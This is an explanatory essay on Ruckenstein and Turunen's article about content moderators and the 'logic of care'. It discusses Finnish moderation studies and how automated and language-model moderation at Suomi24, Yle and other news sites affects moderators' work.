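# Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen on content moderators and the logic of care

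## The article and the Finnish study behind it

"Re-humanizing the platform: Content moderators and the logic of care" is a research article about the people who decide what may stay up on online discussion sites. Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen wrote it at the University of Helsinki. *New Media & Society* published it online in autumn 2019 and in print in 2020 (volume 22, issue 6, pages 1026–1042). Ruckenstein and Turunen argue that most moderation follows a "logic of choice", which treats every post as a separate decision to keep or remove, and that this cleans up conversations without addressing why people write badly in them. They want moderation to follow a "logic of care" instead, roughly meaning that moderators look after a conversation over time.

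Ruckenstein and Turunen do not argue against software as such. In *Unohda median murros* ("Forget the media disruption"), the final report of the project that produced the article, they and their colleagues write that machines free people for other work when they work well and make people resemble algorithms when they work badly. This account is based on that report, Ruckenstein and Turunen's other writings, and works that discuss the article. The outline of the argument above, for instance, follows *Tunteiden, teknologian ja journalismin ristipaineessa* (Rantasila, Väätäjä and colleagues, 2023), a study of comment moderation in Finnish newsrooms.

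### Content moderation as people understood it before 2020

Content moderators decide which user posts stay up, come down or get a response on an online service. Some sites use pre-moderation, where each comment is checked before it appears, while others use post-moderation, where comments appear immediately and unsuitable ones are removed later. Pre-moderation keeps more abuse off the page, but it is expensive. One interviewee at a Finnish media company told Rantasila and colleagues that covering most hours of the week would take three to five full-time positions, and that discussions die out when comments are delayed for hours.

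Sites also differ in who does the checking. Some leave it to volunteers, who enforce standards their own community has set. Others pay people to apply a standard set of rules. According to Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, these moderators may work for the platform itself, small firms that specialise in moderation, large outsourcing companies, or websites that hand out the work piece by piece. On a big platform, users and software flag suspect material, which goes into a queue, and a moderator compares each item with the company's policy. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* puts the time for a decision at about 10 to 30 seconds, and a moderator may make thousands of decisions in a shift. Some employers audit the results and expect more than 95 percent of decisions to match company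 standards.

Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, did much to make this work known. She coined the term "commercial content moderation" for the paid form of it and wrote her doctoral dissertation on it in 2014. Her 2019 book, *Behind the Screen*, was the first book-length ethnography (a study based on close contact with the people concerned) of these workers. According to the book's page at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, people rather than an algorithm are the main shield against violent and hateful uploads, and there are more than 100,000 of them, mostly invisible by design. That figure may be out of date, since Spence and colleagues trace an estimate of the same size to 2014 and think the number has probably grown.

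Roberts also wrote that moderators would tell her the job had not harmed them, then tell stories in which it had plainly affected them and their relationships. Spence and colleagues found the same pattern in interviews with 11 paid moderators from eight countries who had to view child sexual abuse material. Some said they were fine but, when questioned further, always gave examples of past or present trouble. Across the group, symptoms such as intrusive thoughts and avoiding children resembled those of repeated trauma.

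In *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon describe platforms that, despite automation, still need people to validate their models and to step in when the models fail. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports in *Inside content moderation* (2025) that the cases left for people are often the hardest and most distressing, and that the big companies frequently send them to workers employed on precarious terms in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines.

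The Finnish setting is smaller than the very large platforms described so far. It consists of a national discussion forum and the comment sections of news sites, in a language with few speakers. In six of the media outlets that Rantasila and colleagues covered, journalists did at least part of the moderation themselves, and four had outsourced it to another company. The work can still be grinding, and some of their interviewees suspected that outsourced moderators, faced with so many comments, worked by rote and grew numb to abuse. But someone who reads the same site for years can at least get to know its regulars and recurring arguments, unlike a moderator with 20 seconds per item and a queue from another continent. A researcher who asks about skill therefore has a better chance of finding it in the Finnish setting.

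### The authors and their project

Ruckenstein is now professor of Emerging Technologies in Society at Helsinki, and Data School's *Minna Ruckenstein* profile lists the repair and renewal of algorithmic systems among her current themes. Trained partly in anthropology, she collects people's accounts of living with technology and asks what they reveal, even where the facts in them are wrong. Her book *The Feel of Algorithms* consists largely of such material; the University of Helsinki's *New Book* announcement describes first-person stories about the emotions that algorithms stir up, some of them mistaken or fearful. Vehkoo (2022) gives an example in *Different Routes*, a journalist's profile of her research. Many of Ruckenstein's interviewees believe that Facebook listens in through their phones, though there is no evidence that it does. She treats the belief as information about how advertising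 feels to the people who receive it.

Turunen was a postdoctoral researcher at the same consumer research centre. She and Ruckenstein presented their work on moderation at a Helsinki conference on "moral machines" in March 2019, some months before the article came out. The presentation's title referred to "delegated" moderation work.

The article came from a two-year project that Ruckenstein led from January 2018 to December 2019. The Helsingin Sanomat Foundation, named after the Finnish daily newspaper, gave 114,600 euros, and the University of Helsinki added 39,390. The team set out to study the business models that dominate the media, how marketers divide up and understand their audiences, and how algorithmic systems affect media work. The article falls under the third topic. A fourth member of the team, the doctoral researcher Tuukka Lehtiniemi, worked mainly on the data economy.

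Pirjo Väyrynen, an expert on moderation and online discussion, was more than an adviser to the project. The project report describes her as a central source of information and as the team's contact to a wide network of experts. Her experience helped the researchers understand their findings and place them in the longer history of social media and of the current argument over hate speech.

Two media organisations also cooperated with the team. Aller Media, which then owned the discussion forum Suomi24, used a moderation tool from Utopia Analytics, while the public broadcaster Yle used one built by the software firm Vincit. In the first year, the researchers gathered information from the two organisations and watched the tools come into use. In the second, they returned to discuss their findings.

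### The interviews and the April workshop

The evidence comes mainly from interviews, some of which the team had finished by the spring of 2018. On 25 April they held a workshop in Helsinki called "Verkon vartijat" ("Guardians of the net"), with a subtitle about the machine, the moderator and other forces. Thirteen people attended, not counting the organisers, and all of them had done moderation or worked with it. They came from media houses in the capital region and from companies that sell moderation services. They heard four short talks and then worked through tasks at their tables.

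Qualitative researchers call this member checking, which means taking an interpretation back to people who know the work to check whether it holds up. Ruckenstein and colleagues report that the discussion supported the interviews, let them test their findings, and taught them more about the moderator's many roles and how people and machines divide the work. In their feedback, participants thanked the team for bringing moderators together and for opening a conversation about important media work that nobody talks about. The team liked the format so much that they ran eight workshops on the project's themes instead of the three planned, and used them to gather and analyse material as well as present it.

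The Yle journalist Björksten (2018) reports in *Try to inject hate speech, AI will weed it out* that Yle's system went live in mid-May 2018. This was about three weeks after the workshop. Suomi24 had been using its tool since 2017. So what moderators told the researchers that spring about everyday work beside a machine can hardly have come from using Yle's system in full operation.

The article is probably based on interviews with moderators from several organisations, with Suomi24 as the best-documented case. The project report describes two cooperating organisations, two different tools, and a workshop that drew on several media houses and moderation firms. This description of the interviewees is still an inference, because the project report does not name their employers or give the number of interviews, and the mix of people at the workshop need not match the mix in the interviews. Readers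 often take the article for a study of a single platform because the title has "platform" in the singular, and because Suomi24 is the only site mentioned when Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, describe how Helsinki researchers followed the arrival of automated moderation.

### What a study like this can and cannot show

Interviews suit Ruckenstein and Turunen's question because skilled moderators can explain much of what a log of removed comments leaves out, including why they hesitated, what they knew about the commenter, and what they did besides removing comments. They can also describe where a new tool helps or hinders them, and colleagues in a workshop will usually catch a badly mistaken interpretation.

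Measuring how often the machine or the moderator is wrong would require drawing a sample of posts, having several people judge them independently, and comparing their judgements with the recorded decisions. Impressions are less reliable, as a dispute at the tabloid *Iltalehti* shows. In 2021 a rumour spread that the paper was removing comments friendly to the left, and people suspected its automated moderation. The editors looked up individual decisions for people who had complained. Vehkoo reports that some removals were mistaken, but that people, not the machine, had typically made them. Complaints are not a random sample, so this does not give an error rate, but it shows that confident claims about a machine's failings can be wrong.

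The study's design also cannot show how moderation affects the people who write and read comments. That requires comparing discussions, which some researchers have done. Rantasila and colleagues cite several studies in which comment threads stayed more civil when a journalist took part. This is encouraging for those who favour more involved moderation, but the studies concern journalists joining discussions rather than moderators doing their routine work. In November 2019, after the article was published, the Helsinki project turned to people affected by moderation, holding a workshop for three associations that had experienced inconsistent removals on social media. One was a Finnish psoriasis association whose page Facebook had taken down, apparently because a picture of a woman diving was too sexual.

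The moderators' views may not be typical. Nothing in the project report suggests a random sample, and the workshop participants all came from the capital region. People who give up part of a working day to talk about moderation probably care about it more than most. Väyrynen was a source, gave the team access to the network and helped interpret the results, so if the team found its interviewees and workshop guests through the same contacts, the agreement between the two groups is weaker confirmation than it looks. These limits don't make the findings wrong, but the findings describe the moderators who took part and may not apply to moderators in general.

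Rantasila and colleagues interviewed 11 people in 2019 and 2020, ten of them in media company jobs closely tied to comment moderation and one at a technology firm that sold moderation services. They chose the interviewees to cover five major Finnish media groups, which together owned 97 newspapers. In these interviews, moderation came across as a laborious, sometimes frustrating chore and a drain on the journalism that the interviewees considered their real job. Ruckenstein and Turunen's workshop guests, also in Finland and at almost the same time, had thanked the two researchers for taking moderation seriously as work. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that the two teams talked to people in different positions, and neither study can show which attitude is more common among Finns who moderate for a living.

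## What "logic of care" means in moderation

Moderation can look like a chore or like skilled work, depending partly on what the moderator is trying to do. Ruckenstein and Turunen describe two possible aims using terms from Annemarie Mol's *The Logic of Care* (2008), a book about how people in the Netherlands live with diabetes and get treatment for it. Mol, a social theorist at the University of Amsterdam, contrasts a "logic of choice" with a "logic of care".

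### Mol's two logics

Mol argues against the idea that health care improves whenever patients get more choice. On this view, a professional supplies the facts, the patient weighs them against her own values and decides, and the rest is carrying out her decision. Mol thinks good treatment is mostly a matter of sharing the work among doctors, nurses, patients, relatives and devices, and adjusting it in light of the results. Her page at the University of Amsterdam describes good care as repeatedly adapting bodies, technologies and daily life to each other until we die.

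One of her examples, which Spinuzzi (2009) retells in *Reading :: The Logic of Care*, concerns a patient trying to keep her blood sugar below 10 millimoles per litre. Under the logic of choice, the number is set first, and she has failed if she goes over it. Under the logic of care, finding a suitable number is an ongoing part of the treatment. If she keeps going over, she and her doctor learn something about how she lives, and perhaps also that 10 was the wrong number for her. Under the logic of choice, a company also stops counting a person who rejects its product as part of its market, while under the logic of care, a carer keeps trying after someone says no.

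Clarke (2010), in *The problem of choice in the logic of care*, traces the two logics to different worries. People who favour choice worry about paternalism, or professionals deciding for others, while people who favour care worry about neglect, which can be mistaken for respect. In the published debate *Care in Practice. On Normativity, Concepts, and Boundaries*, Mol, Moser and colleagues (2010) discuss a time when Mol was worried about amniocentesis, a test in pregnancy that carries some risk of miscarriage, and a nurse told her that it was her own choice.

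Both reviewers admire the book, but think Mol makes choice too easy a target. Spinuzzi finds the contrast between choice and care overdrawn in places, and the consumers in it remarkably credulous. Clarke points out that Mol's market example is an advertisement for a blood sugar monitor, while real patients sometimes choose between whole packages of care from different providers. Mol herself wrote that her logic of care fits only the case she studied, and that a case study offers others questions to ask rather than instructions. The contrast may not work in a comment section, so anyone who uses it there has to argue for it.

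### From the clinic to the comment section

Ruckenstein and Turunen keep both terms, as Rantasila and colleagues' summary of the article confirms, but the person choosing changes from the patient in Mol's clinic to the moderator on a discussion site. The person who wrote the post usually has no say. Moderators still make a series of separate decisions between fixed options, but the patient's freedom, which made choice attractive in the first place, is missing. Patients also go to a clinic because they want help, whereas hardly anyone who posts a rude comment wants a moderator's care.

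The word "care" is also hard to define. Enrico Maria Piras and Alberto Zanutto, two critics in the debate with Mol, worried that without a definition it could describe any activity. Mol and colleagues replied that they meant a way of working, more a verb than a noun, and that defining it at the start would have ended their curiosity before they had learned anything. Researchers can work without a fixed definition, but a site that wants to hire people to moderate with care needs something firmer.

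In moderation, care means looking after a conversation and the people in it over time. A moderator may need to remove a post, but the work continues afterwards, because the person who wrote it will probably be back and the quarrel may go on without them. Moderators also can't judge a post well from its words alone, since the same sentence can be a joke between two regulars and an attack on a newcomer. In *PerspectiveMod*, the language technology researchers Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) likewise say that human moderators support and improve discussions as well as policing them. Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025) use the term "positive moderation" in *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!* The two papers have the same five authors, so they count as one opinion. Encouraging good posts isn't care by itself, because a moderator could also do that one post at a time.

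Suppose a woman has written for years in a forum thread for people who look after elderly parents. Late one night she calls another member a heartless idiot and adds that she can't see the point of any of it any more. A moderator who treats this as a rule decision checks the post against the ban on insults, removes it and sends the standard notice. This takes 20 seconds, and the decision is correct. But it also removes her remark about not seeing the point, and if this was her third removal, she may lose access to the thread for a week.

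A moderator who works with care would probably remove the post too, since the other member is also part of the conversation and shouldn't have to put up with abuse. Then she would read back through the thread. She might find that the woman is usually patient, and that the other member had just told her that people who complain about their parents deserve to end up alone. The moderator would write to the woman to explain the removal, ask how she is and give her the number of a crisis line. She would tell the other member to stop. The next day she would check the thread again, and she might suspend the woman if she had come back angrier. The post comes down in both versions, so a log of removals wouldn't show the difference.

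### Kindness, strain and good employers

Care is different from applying rules kindly, since a moderator can word every removal notice warmly and never look at a thread again. Care can also be harsh. John Law, a contributor to the book behind Mol's debate, studied vets during the mass slaughter of cattle in England's foot-and-mouth epidemic, where caring for an animal could mean giving it a decent death. Pichelstorfer (2012) concludes in *Thematic Review of Annemarie Mol's The Logic of Care* that killing is not necessarily the opposite of care. By the same reasoning, a moderator who bans a persistent bully may be taking good care of a conversation.

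Care is something moderators do, which distinguishes it from the emotional strain the work causes them. Jereza (2021), in *Corporeal moderation*, did fieldwork with outsourced Facebook moderators in the United States and Ireland. She argues that their emotional labour, which they perform for themselves as well as for the platform, lets the company make money from users' posts while harming the moderators. But a moderator can suffer all of that harm while clearing a queue, without communicating with any user.

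Employers can also treat moderators well without having them look after conversations. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues interviewed 19 in-house staff at a mid-size platform they call FanBase. The staff had supportive managers and mental health services, and could opt out of some types of content. Established moderators also had to handle 500 tickets a week, mostly user reports, or about five minutes each in a 40-hour week. That is far more than 10 to 30 seconds, but their work was still measured in tickets. Good treatment does make care easier, because FanBase's moderators had time to check the context of a report and consult colleagues.

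### The page of the Psoriasis Association

Psoriasisliitto, the Finnish Psoriasis Association, lost its Facebook page over a picture of a woman diving. After *Helsingin Sanomat* reported the removal in March 2019, Ruckenstein and colleagues took up the story because it concerned moderation decisions and how people and machines divide the work. They describe it as part of the project's outreach and don't connect it with Ruckenstein and Turunen's article.

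Both the logic of care and the logic of choice can explain why Facebook was wrong to take down the whole page. Psoriasis is a skin disease, and the rest of the page showed that a patients' association had posted the picture. A moderator who was looking after the page's users would have written to the association first. But a defender of the logic of choice can reasonably reply that somebody or something misapplied the rule. A picture of a woman diving is not sexual content on any sensible reading, so an accurate decision would have saved the page even if the moderator had given no thought to its users' needs.

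The team's November 2019 workshop gives this answer some support. Psoriasisliitto attended with two other associations, Imetyksen tuki, which supports breastfeeding, and Tunne Rintasi, whose name means "know your breasts". Väyrynen was there to explain the moderator's side. Ruckenstein and colleagues complained that the companies don't explain their inconsistencies, and wanted platforms' practices to become clearer and more consistent. A good rule, properly applied, would provide much of the clarity and consistency they wanted.

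The team's background research suggests otherwise. They found many international cases and sorted them into women's bodies, art that shows nudity, and marginalised bodies, such as those of people who are ill, fat or thin. If the same groups keep losing posts and pages, accurate decisions won't be enough, because the rule itself doesn't suit them. The company can write an exception for breastfeeding, but then it will need another for skin disease. Mol's patient and doctor treated repeated high readings as a reason to reconsider the target, and a platform could treat repeated complaints as a reason to reconsider the rule. So the psoriasis case is weak evidence that each decision needs care, and better evidence that the rules need it.

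### Care as part of a moderator's day

Later research shows moderators doing something close to what Ruckenstein and Turunen recommend. *What Do Content Moderators Do?* (2026), whose authors include Dimitra Petrakaki and Andreas Kornelakis, is a study of Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where patients publish stories about their health care. The researchers followed the work over time, interviewing moderators and reading the platform's guidelines. They sorted what they found into five practices, which King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) explains:

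| Practice | What the moderators do |
|---|---|
| Application of rules | Check that a story meets the guidelines, which gives them confidence but which some found desensitising over time |
| Quantification | Give the story a score or category, so that experienced colleagues handle the most complex or distressing ones |
| Objectification | Separate the facts about the patient's treatment from the emotional part of the story |
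| Verification | Go back to the author if an account feels disjointed or resembles stories under other names |
| Care | Go beyond the platform's remit, which might include breaking confidentiality if they think a user's life is at risk |

The *Journal of Management Studies* summary *Emotion-less or Emotion-al?* describes small pockets of discretion in which moderators' feelings about a story lead them to bend the rules. Care is then an occasional exception in a tightly controlled system, whereas Ruckenstein and Turunen want it to shape the whole job. The difference matters to an employer, who can easily tolerate some rule-bending but would have to change staffing and schedules to reorganise the whole job. Mol might also count some of the moderators' other practices as care, such as writing back to an author or passing a distressing story to someone with more experience. Care Opinion has a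 strong social service ethos, so if its moderators find only pockets of room for care, those on a large commercial platform probably find less.

Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current or former trust and safety professionals, the people at online companies who deal with harmful content and behaviour, for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. They conclude that emotion is an asset in this work rather than a liability. They describe expertise as resting on skills such as curiosity, collaboration and seeking out several perspectives, and report that the interviewees wanted to protect users.

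This is weaker evidence for care in moderation than it sounds. Most of the interviewees were or had been managers or directors, although more than a third had worked in content moderation or customer service. All but two still worked in the tech sector. Shulruff and Menking also acknowledge an earlier study by Denyer Willis, based partly on 64 interviews, which found that such professionals mainly protect their companies. Emotional skill can serve the logic of choice just as well. They cite the sociologist Wang, who describes workers using controlled empathy to fit messy situations into a bureaucracy's ready-made categories.

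### Paternalism, unequal treatment and pay

Some people would rather lose a post than have a stranger ask how they are, and a moderator who reads someone's old comments to help them may look like one who is spying on them. The best reply to these objections is that the moderator already overruled the user by removing the post, and that an explanation and a question are less high-handed than silence. Mol also treats patients as active participants, so a moderator who follows her should pay attention to how the user responds. This is slightly at odds with the carer who keeps trying after a refusal. The reply also doesn't cover breaking confidentiality, which overrides the user and is justified only by a danger to life.

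Unequal treatment is a more serious problem. Suppose two people post the same insult, and the moderator sends a friendly message to the regular she knows but suspends the stranger. The stranger can hardly appeal against a moderator's feel for the thread. Mauro Turrini, another critic in the debate with Mol, raised the medical version of this objection, arguing that systems of control are better than care at showing who is responsible for an error. Mol and her co-editors answered that blame depends on the circumstances. A doctor who was playing golf while a student did the work may deserve blame, but a care assistant may not if she had five minutes for a task that takes five minutes only under test conditions. That is a fair point about moderators with quotas, but it doesn't tell the stranger which rule she broke or whether other people get away with breaking it.

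The 33 moderation professionals in the workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) wanted moderation to be both consistent and contextual. One way to get both is to have rules limit the penalties moderators can impose and let care guide how they help people. A suspension would then need a stated rule and a route of appeal, while a private message or a second look at the thread would not. Moderators would lose some flexibility, since they couldn't suspend someone on a hunch about where a thread was heading.

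Colleagues can check some of the remaining judgement. At FanBase, moderators got a second opinion before deleting any very large chat room. They once spent an hour or two arguing about false election claims in right-wing rooms. One analyst, who thought most of the team was quite left-leaning, suggested that they were overcompensating for a perceived bias against the right. The team reached no real conclusion and seems to have ended up warning some individual users. The discussion was slow, but it brought the possible bias into the open.

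The word "care" may also suit employers who want to pay less, because people often expect carers to work partly out of goodwill. Sharma, in *Click-work as Care Work*, argues that the word can help moderators instead. She uses the political theorist Joan Tronto's definition of care as work that maintains, continues and repairs the world, and she wants society to recognise outsourced moderation as necessary care work. Blackwell draws on the history of care work in computing to encourage solidarity among the people who do it.

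Sharma uses "care" much more broadly than Ruckenstein and Turunen do. She counts clearing a queue at 20 seconds per item as care work, while they would say a moderator working that way is following the logic of choice. An employer could exploit the difference by praising moderators for their care without giving them time for it. Recognition alone also doesn't seem to bring good pay. FanBase's staff felt that the company respected them, but Roberts and colleagues still judged that it did not pay or support the work adequately. Sharma's argument is therefore more useful to moderators who can bargain, and she links it to the Africa Content Moderators Union, which is trying to do so.

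## Where automation and care collide

The moderators in Ruckenstein and Turunen's study hoped that software that sorts posts would give them more time to look after conversations. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, cites their article as showing that commercial moderators imagine handing repetitive "cleaning" to machines and turning to care, for instance by cultivating a site's discussion culture. But according to Rantasila and colleagues, the forum moderators Ruckenstein and Turunen interviewed felt that an automated system had sped up their work but also made it more mechanical and taken it further from the logic of care.

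### The argument in steps

The case for a collision between automation and care has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Care requires moderators to interact with the people in a conversation and deal with the causes of bad behaviour. Ruckenstein and Turunen argue this in the article.
2. Automated moderation handles posts one at a time and gives each of them one of a few fixed outcomes. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi describe Suomi24's system in roughly these terms.
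3. Moderators who work beside such a system start to work more like it. This is Ruckenstein and Turunen's finding from their interviews.
4. The time that the system saves goes into handling more posts, and little of it goes into looking after conversations. This premise comes from Rantasila and colleagues rather than from Ruckenstein and Turunen.
5. Therefore automated moderation reduces care.

Ruckenstein and Turunen don't hold that automation always defeats care. In the project report, Ruckenstein and colleagues say that machines that work well free people for other tasks. The University of Helsinki announced the article under a heading that translates roughly as "Skilful AI-assisted moderation serves the quality of online discussion". The conclusion should therefore be conditional, and the condition belongs in the fourth premise, because a site's owner decides what happens to the saved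 time.

"Working well" must then mean more than accuracy. Suppose a site buys software that never makes a mistake and dismisses all its moderators but one, who spends her day on the few posts the software passes to her. Nobody is left to look after the conversations. Software that made mistakes could do less harm if the site kept its moderators and had them spend half the day reading threads.

### How Suomi24's system decides

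Utopia Analytics builds a separate model for each customer. Suomi24's model learned what a removable post tends to look like from the forum's record of what human moderators had removed. When someone posts on the forum, Suomi24's software automatically sends the post to Utopia, and the model accepts or rejects it. If the post is borderline or unlike anything in the existing data, the model may pass it to a human moderator, whose decision becomes a new training example and keeps the model up to date. The model's sensitivity is also adjustable, so the forum can have a stricter or more lenient filter even if its moderators' views on what to remove stay the same.

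In *Will AI be able to moderate online discussions like humans?* (2017), Utopia Analytics says that AI can take on routine tasks but can't fully replace human intelligence.

The model learns from a record of removals, so it learns nothing from care that leaves posts in place. A moderator may, for example, change a whole thread by writing to a user or by joining a quarrel to calm it. Moderators also correct the model mostly on the posts it passes to them, so if it confidently accepts a cruel remark, the staff may not find out unless a user complains.

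### The messages that vanished

Soon after Suomi24 introduced the system, users noticed that messages were disappearing from conversations, apparently at random. Some came up with conspiracy theories about an attack on free speech. Others looked for a pattern, saw that similar messages, such as those with links, were vanishing, and blamed a weird, malfunctioning AI for sabotaging their discussions. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi think the cause was more likely bugs or inconsistencies in the forum's own technical system, which would make this an everyday IT failure.

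Suomi24's staff discussed the false removals openly with users. They explained how the work was divided between people and the machine, and said they had restored wrongly removed messages. In a blog post they admitted the AI wasn't perfect but called it "an indispensable assistance in a service of this scale".

Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi treat the episode as repair work, the continuing human effort to find and fix what goes wrong when an automated system is in use. The work was also closer to care than most queue moderation, because staff had to listen to users and answer them. But moderators working through a queue would have struggled to spot this fault, because a message that a bug deletes probably never reaches the queue. Users spotted it by reading their own threads, and a moderator who read threads regularly might have spotted it too.

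### Two moderators in place of 38

Suomi24 reports that its users start about 31,000 threads and write 315,000 comments a month. If each thread opens with one post, that makes 346,000 posts. The table assumes that a moderator needs one minute per post and works 150 hours a month.

| Share of posts that people read | Posts a month | Hours a month | Full-time moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 346,000 | about 5,800 | 38 |
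| 10 percent | 34,600 | about 580 | 4 |
| 5 percent | 17,300 | about 290 | 2 |

The 5 percent figure is an assumption, and the 10 percent figure is based on Björksten's report that Yle's system accepted about 90 percent of comments, rejected 2 percent and left just under 10 percent for people to decide. The share of Suomi24 posts that need human review could be lower or higher than either figure. A small forum team could review 5 or 10 percent of posts, but not all of them. Even at 20 seconds per post, the pace of some moderators on the largest platforms, reading everything would take 13 people.

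Two moderators read 5 percent of the posts, and nobody on the staff reads the other 329,000. The two see roughly one post for every two new threads. They see it because the model couldn't classify it, so it is a poor guide to what is going on in the thread. They won't notice that a regular has grown bitter over the past month, or that everyone ignores a certain newcomer.

The woman in the thread for people looking after elderly parents would probably get no help from this system. The model would probably reject her insult, and no person would read the worrying remark alongside it. The model might well accept the cruel post that provoked her, because it contains no swearing or threat. If the model is confident about both posts, neither reaches the two moderators.

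Few forums would have employed 38 moderators, and many posts probably went unread before automation, so the software didn't take 36 people away from caring for conversations. The calculation also suggests that some care would be fairly cheap. If the owner hired two more moderators and kept them out of the queue, they would have 300 hours a month. At 20 minutes a case, which is enough to read back through a thread and write to someone, they could handle 900 cases. That is about 3 percent of new threads, so they would have to choose carefully.

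### What newsrooms did with the time

Yle looks like the clearest case of automation failing. Its system learned from decisions that full-time moderators had made years earlier, when the site last had open comments. In October 2018, five months after the launch, Björksten wrote that the system had already improved the quality of discussion, though he worked for Yle and conceded that subtly snide comments were its biggest challenge. In January 2020 Yle announced that it was giving up the system. It claimed in the headline of its news story, which Ruckenstein and colleagues cite, that only the human eye can make out the tones of a discussion. *Helsingin Sanomat* also dropped automated moderation that year. Rantasila and colleagues report that both organizations had poor experiences with automated moderation and became customers of a moderation service run mainly by people at STT, the Finnish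 news agency.

Yle could do this because it had been getting only about 20,000 comments a month. At a minute each, people could read those in about 330 hours, which is a little over two full-time jobs. Suomi24 has 17 times as many posts. The change also didn't necessarily bring more care, because the outsourced moderators Rantasila and colleagues heard about had no direct contact with the newsrooms they worked for.

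The best example of care at Yle dates from the automated period. After the reporter Tiina Merikanto published an article about a man who had killed himself, she and several experts joined the readers in the comments. Björksten describes the discussion, which ran to almost 200 comments, as very constructive and informative. He also says that Yle wouldn't have opened its articles to comments without the advances in computer technology, so the software helped make this kind of care possible, at least for a while.

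The *Financial Times* offers a similar example. Marcela Kunova, writing for the trade site Journalism.co.uk, reports in *Keeping the conversation clean* that automation frees the newspaper's moderators to find valuable comments that might be overlooked and build a community of readers. In *How the FT is using AI for its comments section*, Roush (2024) quotes her as saying that the moderators at first checked every decision the machine made, and that it took a couple of months to get the decisions right. This is the newspaper's view of its own tool, but it fits what Ruckenstein and colleagues say about machines that work well. *Governing the “Third Half of the Internet”*, a book chapter on news comments, describes the same division of labour. It concludes that AI tools are mainly used to keep toxic comments out, while promoting constructive ones is a more recent development.

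Other newsrooms have used the gains from automation to expand commenting. *How Iltalehti became the frontrunner in responsibility with AI?*, a customer story on Utopia Analytics' website, quotes the tabloid as saying that automation halved the average publishing delay and raised the number of daily comments by 30 percent. In *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, Rajadesingan found that the arrival of AI-assisted moderation at *The New York Times* coincided with an increase in articles open to comments. The increase was smaller for articles on contentious social issues, where discussions presumably need the most care.

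More comments mean that more people get to have their say, but the extra volume makes automation hard to reverse. One person interviewed by Rantasila and colleagues described an attempt to switch the AI off for a week as a test. So many more people were commenting by then that terrible queues formed and the moderators could no longer do their jobs. This supports the fourth premise better than anything that happened at Yle, because a site whose traffic has grown with automation can't give its moderators their time back without hiring more of them.

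### Mistakes by people and machines

Handing decisions back to people wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. At *Iltalehti*, people had typically made the wrongful removals that readers blamed on the machine. Readers had some reason to be suspicious because, as Vehkoo explains, the founder and chairman of Utopia Analytics was Tom Packalén, a member of parliament for the right-wing populist Finns Party. But the newspaper's own inquiry found no evidence that the company had adjusted the model in the party's favour.

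The *Iltalehti* finding counts against the view that the machine is the main source of mistakes, but it doesn't show that the machine was better at the job. STT's moderators handled only some of the comments, and if those were the harder ones, the moderators would make more mistakes than the machine even if they were more skilled. The machine also learns from the moderators' work, so it can pick up their biases.

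Barnoy made a more direct comparison, using ten uncivil comments from the American news portal AOL. OpenWeb, the company that runs AOL's comment system, supplied its AI's first decision on each comment and a paid moderator's final one. It also asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up. The AI and the moderators made the same decision on six of the ten comments. The AI approved seven and the moderators five, while users chose to leave comments up 66 percent of the time. Users' decisions matched the AI's 65 percent of the time and the moderators' 54 percent of the time.

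Ten hand-picked comments can't give an error rate, and the users saw them without the surrounding thread. But in three of the four disagreements between the AI and the moderator, the AI approved a comment that the moderator then blocked. OpenWeb has a moderator check such comments after they appear, and that check caught these three. Under Suomi24's arrangement, staff would not normally have looked at them after the AI approved them.

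The users' reasons are even more relevant to the logic of care. In 35 percent of their decisions to leave a comment up, they said it was toxic but not toxic enough to justify removal. Neither accepting nor rejecting such a comment is a very good response. A moderator could leave it up and talk to the person who wrote it.

Some moderators already work this way. Wiesner, Schäfer and Lecheler (2025), in *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation*, interviewed 18 professional moderators, who divided problem comments into clear cases and a "gray area". They deleted the clear cases, sometimes automatically, and handled the grey ones by interacting with commenters or encouraging them to do better. This is close to what the moderators in Ruckenstein and Turunen's study had hoped for, and is evidence that the third premise has exceptions. But moderators can only work this way if the grey comments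 reach them, which doesn't happen when software accepts a post outright.

### Models that read the rules

Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi wrote in 2020 that Suomi24's model never decides what a proper conversation is and only mirrors decisions human moderators have made. This is a useful reminder that people are responsible for the standard. But "only" was a little strong even then, because the model has to extend old decisions to posts nobody has judged, and the sensitivity setting affects how many of those posts it rejects.

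Newer systems don't have to mirror a site's moderators. A site can now give a general-purpose language model its written policy and a comment, and get back a decision with reasons, even if it has no record of past removals. The model still mirrors people in a loose sense, because people write the policy and the model learned from human writing.

At Suomi24, each borderline case that a moderator decided could help train the model, so the moderators' judgement helped set the standard. With a written policy, a manager can change thousands of decisions by editing one sentence, and the policy may never include what the moderators know about regular users. But a written policy is much quicker to fix. If a rule on nudity starts catching posts by patients' associations, staff can reword it that afternoon instead of waiting for enough new examples to retrain a model.

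Language models can also take in context that older filters ignored. The Austrian funding programme netidee describes a master's thesis that tested several models on more than 11,000 German comments labelled by professional moderators, to see whether they decide better when they are also given the article's title, the preceding comments, or similar comments that moderators had already judged. Using earlier judgements brings some of the mirroring back. The moderators Wiesner and colleagues interviewed wanted more advanced tools but thought such tools could not handle comments that depend heavily on context. But the interviews first appeared online in 2023, so these doubts concern older software and may no longer apply.

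Companies are already replacing moderators with AI, though the question isn't settled. Bloomberg Law published *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It’s Bad at the Job* in August 2025, but models have improved a great deal since. Accuracy in moderation is also hard to define. Researchers usually score a model by how often it agrees with professional moderators, and Barnoy warns against treating them as a neutral gold standard, because they apply their employer's rules and manage its risks. A model that always agreed with AOL's moderators would have disagreed with AOL's users in almost half of their decisions.

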